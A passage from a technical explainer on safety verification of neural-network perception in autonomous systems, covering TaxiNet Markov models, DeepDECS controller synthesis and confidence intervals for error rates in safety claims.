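Nobody would accept a system with this failure probability at an airport, though poorly lit images account for much of the risk. The probability is also much higher than most people would guess from the 0.98% for two steps. Chaining twenty independent two-step runs at 0.98% would give 18%, but that calculation is invalid. It uses a different definition of failure, and it ignores that later steps often begin with the aircraft off the centre line or already turned, which changes the probability of failure.

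The effect of starting position is hard to predict without the calculation. Again with probability at least 0.9, the worst-case failure probability is 0.462 if the aircraft starts near the centre with any heading, and 0.399 if it starts on the far right. Some starts near the centre are therefore more dangerous than any start at the right-hand edge, where the aircraft has the least room, so distance from the edge alone is a poor basis for setting the starting conditions.

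Watson and colleagues also apply the method to F1Tenth, a racing competition for model cars, using a simulated car that senses the track with 21 laser distance readings. A run fails if the car hits the edge of the track or takes more than 30 steps over a segment. From a nearly ideal start, the worst-case failure probability is 0.069 over four consecutive right turns and 0.338 over four left turns, and it rounds to zero over four straight segments. The car might therefore be acceptable on a circuit driven clockwise but not counterclockwise, and a single accuracy figure for its network would not show this difference.

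### What the TaxiNet model leaves out

The figures above are exact for the Markov chain, apart from rounding, but the chain only roughly approximates the aircraft's behavior. Grouping continuous measurements into classes hides the size of the errors. If the true heading is −11.6 degrees and the network estimates −11.7, that counts as a straight heading misread as left, and so does an estimate 20 degrees too far left. Since the network's mean error for heading is 7.86 degrees and the middle class is about 23 degrees wide, many of the 2,139 errors of this kind could be small errors near a class boundary.

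The 211 decisive errors are all large. To report a rightward heading as leftward, the network has to skip the whole middle class, which means an error of at least 23.3 degrees, about three times its mean error. Moving the class boundaries slightly might turn many of the 2,139 errors into correct answers, but the 211 would remain gross errors under any reasonable choice of classes.

The classes also simplify the aircraft's movement. In the model, a right turn changes a straight heading to a rightward one whether the aircraft began at −11 degrees or at +11. The model counts two right turns from a straight heading as a failure, although a real aircraft starting at 0 degrees would stay within the 35-degree limit if each turn were less than 17.5 degrees. Păsăreanu and colleagues also leave speed out of the controller's inputs and leave continuous systems to future work.

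Păsăreanu and colleagues make another simplification, which later data can test. They use one confusion matrix for position and another for heading, and multiply the two probabilities. This needs only 25 + 9 = 34 counts, whereas a joint table for all 15 combinations needs 225. In the simplified model, the network reports a straight heading as left with probability 0.304 wherever the aircraft is and whatever position the network reports.

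Watson and colleagues split the same dataset by lighting and published parts of the joint tables. The following counts sum both lighting conditions for a straight heading when the network classified the position as centre.

| True position | Heading reported as straight | Heading reported as left | Heading reported as right | Share reported as left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1,463 | 665 | 44 | 31% |
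| Left | 248 | 804 | 4 | 76% |

The simplified rate of 30.4% is almost exactly right for an aircraft that is actually in the centre, which supports the first step of the calculation above. For an aircraft to the left of centre, the simplified rate is wrong by a factor of two and a half. When the network gets that position wrong, it usually gets the heading wrong too.

The failure probability could rise or fall as a result. A controller that steers right because of this double error moves the aircraft back towards the centre line, which may be harmless or even helpful, but it also turns the heading further from straight. Only a model with the joint table can determine the overall effect. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention such a table as the more precise option, but it spreads the same 11,108 images over 225 cells, an average of 49 per cell.

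### Which errors matter depends on the requirement

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) built a Markov chain from a confusion matrix two years before the TaxiNet study, in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells towards a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56, just before the pavement, if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise.

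The car's network classifies what is on the pavement at every step, and the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It brakes to a stop for a pedestrian, slows to a speed of one for an object and speeds up if the pavement seems empty. The confusion matrix uses illustrative probabilities that were not measured. When a pedestrian is present, the network reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, an object with probability 2/15 and an empty pavement with probability 3/15.

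One case is easy to work out. A car that starts in cell 1 at a speed of 10 and brakes at every step covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which takes it exactly to cell 56. It has no room for an error that makes it speed up. For the first nine steps, though, it does no harm if the network reports the pedestrian as an object, because the car slows down in either case. Only the last reading has to be right, so the probability of stopping correctly is

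(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089

A car whose network recognises the pedestrian in two thirds of its readings has a 9% chance of stopping where it should. (The paper prints 0.895, evidently with a misplaced decimal point.) The probability is generally higher at lower starting speeds, because a slower car takes more readings on the way and has more chances to recover from a mistake.

Badithela and colleagues then vary the network's recall, which is the share of pedestrians it recognises, and its precision, which is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Improving one usually worsens the other, and designers of safety-critical systems tend to favour recall. In the example, higher recall with lower precision makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, as intended, but also more likely to stop when nobody is there. Stopping when nobody is there also breaks a requirement, so maximising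 recall or precision alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

According to *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, an earlier version of their follow-up work, the choice of a good object detector also depends significantly on the design of the planner and controller that use its output. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, therefore propose confusion matrices that replace object classes with the facts mentioned in the requirement, with separate matrices for different distances. For example, if a car has to stop for anyone on a crossing, the relevant fact is whether someone is there. The car still stops if the network counts three pedestrians as two, so a matrix built around the requirement does not record an error.

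## How does a controller use the measured uncertainty?

The TaxiNet study took the aircraft's controller as given and calculated how often it would fail. DeepDECS uses the error rates earlier, while engineers can still choose the controller. Its second stage adds the network's errors to a model of the system, and its third stage searches for controllers that perform well despite those errors.

### Adding perception errors to an ideal model

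The second stage starts with a Markov chain for a system that always perceives the world correctly. Each state records the condition z of the system's own parts, the true state k of the environment, the controller's current settings c, and a marker for whose turn it is. The system acts, the environment takes a new state, and then the controller chooses its settings. In the robot example, k records whether the robot is on a collision course, and c records whether it should wait. Calinescu and colleagues estimate that an engineer who knows probabilistic model checking can write such a model for a small or medium-sized system within a few hours.

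A real controller cannot see k. DeepDECS therefore adds the network's answer k̂ and the check results v to each state. If the environment enters state k with probability P in the ideal model, then in the extended model it enters k with answer k̂ and check results v with probability

P × p(k̂, v | k)

The second factor comes from the confusion matrices. For example, a nearby agent is on a collision course with probability 0.25, and in 3.2% of such cases the network outputs "no collision course" and this output passes the check. The probability of this combination is 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.008.

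The controller's choice may depend on k̂, v, z and its current settings, but not directly on the true state k. Calinescu and colleagues prove that the extended model meets this condition and is a valid Markov chain. The model still includes k because the model checker needs it to detect collisions. A Python program generates the extended model from the ideal model and the confusion matrices.

Researchers often model a controller with imperfect readings as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which lets the controller use everything it has observed so far. Calinescu and colleagues chose a Markov chain because the available POMDP tools could not handle such complex combinations of requirements. A DeepDECS controller can therefore use earlier readings only if the engineer stores them in z. For instance, the driver system described below cannot wait for two readings in a row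 to show an inattentive driver before it issues an alert.

### A simplified robot

A small Markov chain, built from the robot's measured counts, illustrates what the robot gains from the check. It is not a result from the DeepDECS paper. Each time the robot tries to leave a waypoint, the model randomly sets whether another agent is nearby and on a collision course, independently of earlier attempts and with the same probabilities as before (0.8 and 0.25).

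Let a be the probability that an attempt ends with the robot continuing safely, and b the probability that it ends in a collision. Otherwise the robot waits and tries again. It therefore gets past the waypoint safely with probability a / (a + b) and needs 1 / (a + b) attempts on average. If it continues after every "no collision course" answer, a = 0.666 and b = 0.019, as calculated earlier, so it gets past safely with probability 0.972 and needs 1.46 attempts on average.

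If the robot goes on only when such an answer also passes the confidence check, the values are

a = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.579 = 0.547

b = 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.0064

The probability of getting past safely rises to 0.988, and the average number of attempts to 1.81. The table also gives the average time, based on the paper's model, in which the trip to the next waypoint takes 9.95 time units, each wait takes 5, and continuing on a collision course adds 2.57.

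| What the robot does when another agent is nearby | Probability of no collision | Average attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes on | 0.800 | 1.00 | 10.5 |
| Goes on after any "no collision course" answer | 0.972 | 1.46 | 12.3 |
| Goes on only if that answer passed the check | 0.988 | 1.81 | 14.0 |
| Always waits | 1 | 5.00 | 30.0 |
| Waits only on real collision courses (perfect perception) | 1 | 1.25 | 11.2 |

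Using the check cuts the collision probability from 2.8% to 1.2% but adds 1.7 time units. On a longer journey, the robot could pass nine such waypoints instead of three before its chance of avoiding a collision fell below 0.9.

Part of this gain comes from waiting more, since the other agent may be gone at the next attempt. A robot without the check could also reach 0.988 by proceeding after a random 17% of its "no collision course" answers and waiting after the rest, but it would need 3.52 attempts and 22.6 time units. The check therefore saves more than a third of the time at this level of safety.

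### Searching for the best trade-offs

Of the two controllers in the table that use the network, one is faster and the other is safer, so the choice depends on what the designers value. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other available controller does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The controller that takes 22.6 time units with a safety level of 0.988 is not Pareto-optimal once the check is available, because a faster controller is equally safe. The Pareto-optimal controllers form the Pareto front, and the designers pick one of them.

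The third stage of DeepDECS searches for this front among the controllers that meet the constraints. The robot's controller has one adjustable probability of waiting for each combination of answer and check result. Calinescu and colleagues try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11² = 121 controllers without a check and 11⁴ = 14,641 with one check. PRISM calculates the collision-free probability and the average time for each controller. The search discards controllers that break the constraint and keeps the remaining ones that lie on the front.

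By sometimes waiting at random, a controller can reach trade-offs between safety and speed that fixed rules miss. In the simplified chain, if the robot always goes on after a passed "no collision course" answer and half the time after a failed one, its collision-free probability is 0.980 and its average time is 13.1. Both values lie between those of the two fixed rules.

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because each extra check doubles the number of adjustable values. For larger problems, Calinescu and colleagues use EvoChecker, which runs a genetic algorithm: it repeatedly recombines and alters promising controllers and keeps the better ones. It usually finds good controllers but may miss the best.

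The chosen controller suits only one network, because retraining the network changes its confusion matrices. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to handle retraining by measuring the updated network's uncertainty and using it to synthesise a new controller.

### What the theorems guarantee

Calinescu and colleagues compare controllers with perfect and imperfect perception through one equation. Let x(k̂, v) be the probability that the robot waits after answer k̂ with check results v. Its overall probability of waiting when the true state is k is

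x(k) = Σ p(k̂, v | k) · x(k̂, v)

where the sum covers all answers and check results. A robot that goes on only after a passed "no collision course" answer waits on 96.8% of collision courses and in 42.1% of harmless encounters. A robot with perfect perception could deliberately wait with the same two probabilities, and in the model it would have exactly the same collision rate and travel time. Perfect perception can therefore achieve anything that imperfect perception can. Engineers can use this result before they have a network: if no controller meets the constraints in the ideal model, a better network will not help.

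A robot with perfect perception can avoid all collisions by waiting on every collision course, and it can go on in every harmless encounter. In the test data for the real network, each of the four combinations of answer and check result occurred on at least 180 collision courses. To rule out collisions, the robot would therefore have to wait after all four, which means whenever another agent is nearby. It would then need 5 attempts on average instead of 1.25.

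The general theorem requires only that the same combination of answer and check results occurs in two different true states. Then, for infinitely many sets of requirements, no controller that uses the network can match the results of perfect perception.

The theorem about added checks, mentioned earlier, means an extra check never makes the best available controller worse. The proof is that any controller that works without the new check can still be used with it, by acting the same way whether the check passes or fails. For the robot, the miss rates of 0.032 for passed answers and 0.063 for failed ones add up to the original 0.095, so ignoring the check gives 0.972 again.

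The proof assumes the probabilities are known, but engineers have to estimate them. Suppose they had a hundredth of the robot's data, with 56 collision courses of which the network missed 5. A check that passed or failed answers by coin toss would split these 5 misses 4 to 1 or more unevenly three times in eight. If only one miss passed, a robot that moved on only when a "no collision course" answer passed the check would seem to collide at 0.8% of waypoints. With the robot's measured miss rate of 9.5%, the true figure would be 2.1%. A search for the best estimates tends to pick such lucky splits, and every useless check creates more of them.

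The theorem also concerns the best controller that exists, which a search may not find. An extra check gives a genetic algorithm many more controllers to explore, so with fixed computing time it could return a worse controller than it would without the check.

### The robot's requirements

The robot had to avoid a collision with a probability of at least 0.9. Within that limit, the designers wanted to maximise the probability and minimise travel time. The paper's model covers one waypoint and the trip to the next, so the limit applies to a single stretch, although the paper describes it as a requirement on the journey. A robot that only just met the limit on each of ten stretches would complete all ten without a collision with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

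The printed model also contains a mistake. It starts with the robot marked as on a collision course and doesn't clear the mark when no other agent is nearby. A robot that finds an empty path when it first looks, which happens with probability 0.2, would count as having collided. No controller could score above 0.8 in this model, yet the published results are above 0.9, so they presumably come from a different version. The public repository of Calinescu and colleagues also contains the model files, which could show whether they do.

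### Alerts for inattentive drivers

The driver system comes from Safe-SCAD, a self-driving car project whose team developed DeepDECS, according to the University of York. Every four seconds, the network rates the driver's attention at one of three levels. The controller then chooses one of the eight possible combinations of visual, sound and vibration alerts, including no alert. The data came from a study of drivers in a simulator. Calinescu and colleagues used 60% to train the network, 15% to calibrate and validate it, and 25% to measure its errors.

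In the model, the alerts affect how the driver's attention changes. For example, the preprint by Calinescu and colleagues gives a probability of 0.998 that an attentive driver who receives no alerts is still attentive at the next reading, and 0.809 that an inattentive driver who receives all three alerts is still inattentive.

The requirements limit two scores, risk and nuisance. Each reading adds 1 to the risk score if the driver is semi-attentive and 4 if the driver is inattentive. Alerts add to the nuisance score, and they add more when the driver is already attentive. All three alerts together add 20 for an attentive driver and 6 for any other. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected risk must be at most 100 and the expected nuisance at most 6,000, and the designers want both to be as low as possible.

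A 45-minute trip has 675 readings. The risk limit would allow 25 inattentive readings, or 100 seconds, if the driver were attentive the rest of the time. The nuisance limit is much looser. A system that kept the sound and vibration alerts on for the whole trip with an attentive driver would score 5,400 and still meet the limit. Both limits apply to the average over many trips, so a single trip may exceed them.

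Each driver controller follows a fixed rule with no random choices. Without a check there are only 8³ = 512 such rules, but with both checks there are 8¹², or about 69 billion. Calinescu and colleagues therefore used EvoChecker for this system, limiting the search to five hours on five processors and 200,000 evaluations for each design. The search for the robot's controllers took less than an hour on an ordinary laptop.

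### Comparing the designs

For both systems, Calinescu and colleagues compared designs with no check, only the confidence check, only the robustness check, and both checks. They measured the quality of each Pareto front with two metrics. Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from points on the perfect-perception front to the nearest point on the front under study, so smaller is better. Hypervolume is the area between a front and a fixed poor reference point, so larger is better. The preprint gives these values.

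| Design | Robot: IGD | Robot: hypervolume | Driver: IGD | Driver: hypervolume (×10⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.20 | 9.83 | 300.16 | 8.31 |
| Confidence check | 0.14 | 10.00 | 48.35 | 8.93 |
| Robustness check | 0.13 | 10.01 | 77.85 | 8.52 |
| Both checks | 0.11 | 10.03 | 40.78 | 8.94 |

The first check brings most of the improvement in both systems. Adding the second helps the robot slightly, even though both checks depend on the gap between the network's two scores. This is probably because the two checks together sort answers into three levels of certainty instead of two. For the driver system, the confidence check alone is almost as good as both checks together.

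The sizes of these improvements are harder to interpret. The driver values appear to use the raw scores, where nuisance reaches the thousands and risk goes only up to 100. If so, the fall in IGD from 300 to 41 mostly reflects less nuisance and doesn't show how much safer the driver is.

Calinescu and colleagues also tested a baseline that chooses controllers as if the network's answers were always correct. The baseline predicted that only two of its controllers would meet the robot's constraint and that none would meet both limits for the driver system. In operation, the controllers would usually perform differently than predicted.

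Calinescu and colleagues attribute the baseline's overly pessimistic predictions to its trust in a network that raises many false alarms. The robot's network reports a collision course for 39% of nearby agents, when only 25% are on one. In the simplified chain, a robot that goes on after 30% of these reports, and after every "no collision course" answer, avoids a collision with probability 0.906. The baseline would predict 0.879 and reject this controller. Trusting the network can also make predictions too optimistic. For a robot that waits after every report of a collision course, the baseline would predict no collisions, while the actual probability of avoiding one is 0.972.

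The baseline is also easy to beat, since even the DeepDECS design without checks takes the measured error rates into account. A stronger baseline would be a simple handwritten rule, such as waiting whenever the confidence check fails. The search can choose this rule for the robot, so the best controllers it finds are at least as good in the model. Calinescu and colleagues don't report how much better they are.

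### Tests outside the model

The results above are calculations from the Markov chains. In the preprint, Calinescu and colleagues also ran the robot's Pareto-optimal controllers in their simulator, with 100 journeys of each length (100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints). The measured collision probabilities and travel times were closer to the model's predictions on longer journeys. The journal paper does not describe these runs.

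Random variation averages out more over longer journeys, so some convergence is expected even if the model is slightly wrong. But a large error in the model would have left a gap even with more waypoints. The runs therefore support the model as a description of how the simulated robot behaves. They provide no evidence about a real warehouse, where people and vehicles may move differently, because the training and test data came from the same simulator.

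The network's error rates come from real people in a driving simulator, but neither version of the paper describes a test of the driver controllers outside the model, with people using the finished alert system. Drivers might, for example, learn to ignore an alert that often sounds while they are paying attention, but in the model an alert has the same effect throughout a trip.

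## How many test samples does a safety claim need?

Calinescu and colleagues justify the probabilities in DeepDECS with the law of large numbers, which implies that a measured error rate approaches the true one as the dataset grows. But the law gives no margin of error for a finite dataset, whether it has 100 inputs or 49,000. Păsăreanu and colleagues, some of whom also developed DeepDECS, warn that such estimates can be off by an arbitrary amount. A safety claim therefore needs a margin of error for the measured error rate, and the width of that margin depends mainly on how many samples the engineer has of each dangerous situation.

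### The margin for one error rate

Suppose a network makes k errors on n independent samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the error rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. Its lower end L and upper end U solve two equations, where X is the number of errors in n samples and α is the risk of a wrong interval that the analyst accepts:

P(X ≥ k if the true rate is L) = α/2

P(X ≤ k if the true rate is U) = α/2

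If a test finds 3 errors in 100 samples and α = 0.05, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. A true rate of 0.6% would produce three or more errors in only 2.5% of such tests, and a true rate of 8.5% would produce three or fewer just as rarely.

Software computes L as the α/2 quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and U as the 1 − α/2 quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) chose this interval in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* because it does not rely on large-sample approximations. But it assumes that the samples are independent, so thirty nearly identical frames from one second of video count as thirty samples even though they contain little more information than one.

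### From the error rate to the robot

Consider again the simplified robot that goes on only when a "no collision course" answer passes the confidence check. Let a be the share of collision courses that produce such an answer, and b the share of harmless encounters that do. The robot gets past the waypoint without a collision with probability

(0.2 + 0.6b) / (0.2 + 0.2a + 0.6b)

The test data give a = 180/5,621 = 0.032 and b = 25,095/43,379 = 0.579, so the probability is 0.988. The table shows how this probability changes as a varies over its 95% interval and b stays fixed. The last two rows are for hypothetical smaller tests with about the same error rate.

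| Collision courses tested | Dangerous errors | 95% interval for a | Probability of no collision | Waypoints the lower end supports at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,621 | 180 | 2.8% to 3.7% | 0.987 to 0.990 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.2% to 4.5% | 0.984 to 0.992 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 0.970 to 0.998 | 3 |

The estimate of 0.988 on its own would support a journey of nine waypoints. An engineer who allows for an unlucky test can claim seven waypoints with the real dataset, and only three with a test set of 100 collision courses.

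The harmless encounters make up 89% of the test dataset but contribute almost nothing to this margin. Varying b over its 95% interval while holding a fixed changes the result by about 0.0001. A dataset of a million inputs with only 100 collision courses would give essentially the same result as the last row of the table. The number of samples of the rarest dangerous state limits how small the margin can be, so the size of the whole dataset can be very misleading.

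### Making all the intervals hold together

In a large confusion matrix, some of the 95% intervals will probably miss the true rate. An analyst who computes m intervals can correct for this by letting each miss with probability α/m. The probability that at least one misses is never more than the sum of the separate miss probabilities (the union bound), so all m hold together with probability at least 1 − α.

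The robot's two confusion matrices contain eight rates, so each interval needs 99.4% confidence to give 95% joint confidence. This widens the range for the robot from 0.987–0.990 to 0.986–0.991. Intervals widen slowly as the number of rates grows. For rates based on many errors, they become about 1.6 times as wide as single 95% intervals with the 34 entries of the TaxiNet matrices, and about 1.9 times as wide with a joint table of 225 entries.

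Joint intervals also help with lucky splits, which a search for the best controller tends to exploit. All 14,641 robot controllers in the DeepDECS search use the same eight rates. If the engineer fixed the checks in advance and each interval contains the true rate, the range computed from the intervals is correct for every controller, including the one the search picked because it looked best.

A joint guarantee at 95% requires dividing α = 0.05 among all the intervals in the model, across every state. As printed, Peper and colleagues' algorithm divides α only among the possible answers within each state, so each state could have a faulty interval with probability up to 0.05. In one of their models, which has 576 states, this allows for about 29 states with a faulty interval on average.

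### The worst case in an interval Markov model

For the robot, a short formula shows which end of each interval is worse. Larger systems need a different approach, in which an interval Markov model gives a range for each transition probability and the model checker finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that any permitted values can produce. The probabilities of the transitions out of each state must still add up to one, so they can't all take their worst values.

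For example, the ranges below are calculated for the row of the TaxiNet matrix in which the aircraft points right. They hold jointly for that row with 95% confidence.

| Network reports | Measured probability | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.107 | 0.091 to 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Straight | 0.377 | 0.351 to 0.404 | 0.387 |
| Right | 0.516 | 0.488 to 0.543 | 0.488 |

The model checker first gives every answer its lowest permitted probability, which leaves about 0.07 to distribute. "Left" is the most dangerous answer because it can make the controller turn the aircraft further right, so it gets as much of the remaining probability as its range allows. "Straight" gets the rest, and the correct answer stays at its minimum. For a run of many steps, the model checker works backwards from the last step, because the ranking of answers at each step depends on how dangerous the next states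 are.

The resulting claim contains two probabilities with different meanings. Peper and colleagues simulated an agent that crosses a square area towards a waypoint, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. With 95% confidence, their model gives a probability of at least 0.69 that the agent gets there from the far corner within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The 0.69 is a lower bound on the fraction of such journeys that succeed, and the 95% is how often a dataset collected in this way would lead to a true claim.

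This method handles long runs easily. The model has about 16,000 transitions, and checking a model of this kind took about 15 seconds. But the bounds can be very loose. Peper and colleagues report that model checking bounded the agent's probability of success between 0.58 and 1, although the agent succeeded in all 1,000 simulated journeys in the same environment. Those journeys alone give a lower bound of 0.995 on that probability, with 99% confidence.

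Anyone who can simulate the complete system, including the camera, may therefore get a much tighter result by running the simulation. But the simulated journeys test only one controller and one starting position, whereas the table of error rates can be reused for others. Building the table also requires only labelled readings, which are easier to obtain for a real aircraft than a thousand journeys that might end off the taxiway.

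Much of the looseness comes from dividing the area into square tiles, because the model must allow for every position within a tile. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed probability rose from 0.036 with tiles one unit wide to 0.9998 with tiles half a unit wide. However, the smaller tiles increase the number of tiles from 144 to 576, so at 200 estimates per tile, the test needs 115,200 estimates instead of 28,800.

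The second experiment simulated a car that estimates its position from images, and used 100 images for each of 1,008 tiles. The two starting states reported as verified, each with a probability of 0.9991, put the car high on the final slope and close to its top speed. A guarantee for a car starting at the bottom of the valley would be more informative.

### Confidence intervals from a formula

The TaxiNet study used FACT, a tool that Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson published in 2016. Its inputs are a Markov chain with symbols in place of the unknown probabilities, a property in PCTL, the accepted error level and the observed counts. FACT works in two stages:

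1. Parametric model checking turns the chain and the property into a formula. For the simplified robot, this would be the fraction with a and b given above.
2. FACT computes joint confidence intervals for the unknown probabilities from the counts, then searches for the smallest and largest values of the formula within them.

Each symbol has one value throughout the formula. This matters for TaxiNet because the model uses the same heading error rates at all five positions. An interval model checker may use a different value at each position and step, even though the true rate is a single unknown number, so the range it computes can be wider than necessary.

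FACT's weakness is speed. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not get it beyond N = 4 within two hours, where N is the constant that sets the length of the run. The published model counts from 1 and stops when it reaches N, so N = 4 covers only three control steps, which is too few for a claim about taxiing. PRISM, using the measured rates without intervals, took less than 0.1 seconds for N = 30.

FACT also worked less well for small probabilities. The probability that the aircraft's guard aborts the run is around one in a million, and the intervals for it did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect the optimisation software in the second stage is the cause, and note that the intervals may still be valid but wider than necessary. Safety analysts hope to establish very small probabilities, so this limitation could matter more for a better system than for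 TaxiNet.

Later work made the first stage faster. Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation*, split a Markov chain into fragments, analysed each one separately and combined the results. Fang, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking*, extended this method, called fPMC, to more kinds of property. Of 84 analyses of a currency-trading system, each limited to 60 minutes, fPMC finished all, while Storm finished 31 and PRISM 15. Its formulas were also much shorter. In an extreme case, one had 2,629 arithmetic operations where Storm's had 593,426.

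Păsăreanu and colleagues considered fPMC but found it not yet mature enough for their models. It might not have helped much anyway. According to Fang and colleagues, Storm is usually faster for models with up to 20 unknown parameters and fPMC for those with more than 30. The TaxiNet model without the guard has only 17, or 26 if it includes errors that never occurred in the test. It is probably difficult more because it grows with each additional step than because of its number of parameters. A shorter formula should also make FACT's second stage easier, but FACT would still have to search for the formula's extreme values.

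The interval model that Peper and colleagues used reaches 100 steps because it does not use the formula. Currently, the choice is often between a looser range for a long run and a tighter range for a very short one.

### Errors that never occurred in the test

TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 leftward headings as rightward, but its true error rate could still be slightly above zero. If the true error rate is p, a test with n samples shows no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n, which is 0.14% for the leftward headings.

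To support a claim that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 readings, an engineer therefore needs about 30,000 samples without a single error. To be likely to pass this test, the network has to be considerably better than the claim. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the claim allows, it passes only 22% of the time. A test that allows one error needs about 47,000 samples for the same claim.

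All these samples must show the state in which the error would matter. Only 11.5% of the robot's test inputs are collision courses, so getting 30,000 collision courses would require about 260,000 inputs with the same mix. TaxiNet's far-left position appears in only 398 of 11,108 images, so getting 30,000 at the same rate would require about 840,000 images.

The TaxiNet matrices contain nine zeros among their 34 entries. These three errors are particularly dangerous.

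| True state | Error that never occurred | Images of this state | 95% upper limit for its rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading left | Reported as right | 2,101 | 0.14% |
| Position far right | Reported as left | 629 | 0.48% |
| Position far left | Reported as right | 398 | 0.75% |

If the network perceives an aircraft at the far left as being on the right, the aircraft may steer left and leave the taxiway. But Păsăreanu and colleagues left all nine errors out of the main interval analysis because including them made FACT too slow. They acknowledge that each error should have its own parameter with a count of zero. The reported intervals therefore assume that these nine errors are impossible, and the stated confidence does not account for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

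They compared the two versions in one case, the probability of a heading failure with N = 3. FACT took 5.8 seconds without the unobserved errors and 140.7 seconds with them, and the intervals differed very little. This is expected, because adding the leftward-heading error at its upper limit of 0.14% raises the two-step failure probability, already 0.98%, by only about 0.01 percentage points.

However, the comparison provides little information about the position errors. An aircraft that starts in the centre needs two control steps to reach the far left, so a misreading there cannot affect a run of two steps. How much an unobserved error matters also depends on the target. A possible error rate of 0.75% per reading makes little difference to a system that often fails for other reasons, but it could determine whether a system meets a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs.

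For interval model checking, Cleaveland and colleagues require every range either to start above zero or to be exactly zero, because their algorithms depend on which transitions are possible. A range from 0 to 0.75% breaks this rule, but an analyst can start it at a tiny positive number instead, which leaves the upper end unchanged and hardly affects the worst case. The algorithm of Peper and colleagues, as printed, creates intervals only for answers that occurred in the data, so it doesn't cover unobserved errors.

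Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest proving that an unobserved error cannot happen, which would justify the zero without more data. But the proof would have to cover every image the camera might take from the far left, and a robustness proof covers only images close to a given one. Without such a proof, the limit of 3/n is the safer assumption.

### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics offers a different way to handle small counts. The analyst chooses a prior, a probability distribution that represents beliefs about the error rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. A common choice for one error rate is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After k errors in n samples, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), with a mean of

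(k + 1) / (n + 2)

For 3 errors in 100 samples, the posterior mean is 3.9%, and the error rate lies between 1.1% and 8.4% with probability 95%. This statement is easier to use than a confidence interval because it is about the rate itself, but it is valid only for someone who accepts the prior. With 180 errors in 5,621 samples, the choice hardly matters, since the interval is again about 2.8% to 3.7%.

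The choice of prior matters much more when the count is zero. For the leftward headings, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 0.14%, the same as the 3/n rule. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1 and gives 0.09%. If an engineer treats 10,000 error-free simulator images as equivalent to real ones and adds them to the uniform prior, the limit falls to 0.025%. The claim becomes almost six times as strong without any new images from the real camera.

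Peper and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, which handles several possible answers, to test whether a model fits data from a new environment. Their uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen each answer once. In their worked example, 28 readings fall on four of eleven possible answers. The updated distribution gives the seven answers that never occurred a combined expected probability of 7/39, or 18%. Adding half a count per answer instead would give 10%. With so few readings for each state, the prior considerably affects the result.

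Leaving an unobserved error out of the model amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can change. A uniform prior at least keeps the error in the calculation.

### Fewer samples in each group

Network checks improve decisions, but they split the errors into smaller groups, which makes each group's error rate less precise. The robot's network missed 533 collision courses, so the 95% interval for the miss rate is about ±8% of the estimate. Of these misses, 180 passed the confidence check and 353 failed it. For the 180 that passed, the interval is about ±15%. If two further checks each halved that group, 45 misses would remain, and the interval would be roughly ±30%.

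TaxiNet's guard shows that the exchange can still be worthwhile. It reduces the number of rightward headings from 1,972 to 1,596 and the number of those misreported as leftward from 211 to 76. The 95% interval for this error rate falls from 9.4–12.1% to 3.8–5.9%. The intervals are far apart, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The guarded interval is also narrower, which agrees with the tighter system-level intervals in the TaxiNet study, although it is wider relative to the error rate.

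The guard helps less with errors that never appeared in the test. It reduces the number of far-left images from 398 to 330, which raises the upper limit on the rate of an unobserved error there from 0.75% to 0.90%. It also raises the number of error types with no observed cases from nine to ten. Without the guard, TaxiNet reported 4 of 2,693 left positions as right, a rate of 0.15%. The guard caught all four, but the remaining 2,168 images only show that the rate is below 0.14%. The guard may have eliminated this error, or the test may have missed it by chance.

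Separate matrices for different conditions divide the data further. Watson and colleagues build one perception abstraction for each environment condition. With 15 combinations of position and heading and two lighting conditions, the 11,108 TaxiNet images would average 370 per row of the joint tables. An error that never occurred in 370 images could still have a rate of 0.8%, and many rows have fewer images.

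An engineer can make up for some of this by choosing which images to collect. The error rates are calculated separately for each true state, so extra images from the far left do not bias them, as long as those images represent what the camera would see there. The extra images would bias figures that pool all states, such as the single pass rate in the TaxiNet guard model, so the engineer would need a separate pass rate for each state. With that change, 10,000 more images from the two outermost positions would strengthen the safety claim far more than 10,000 from the centre line, where TaxiNet already has 4,084.

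## Do error rates measured on single images hold over a whole run?

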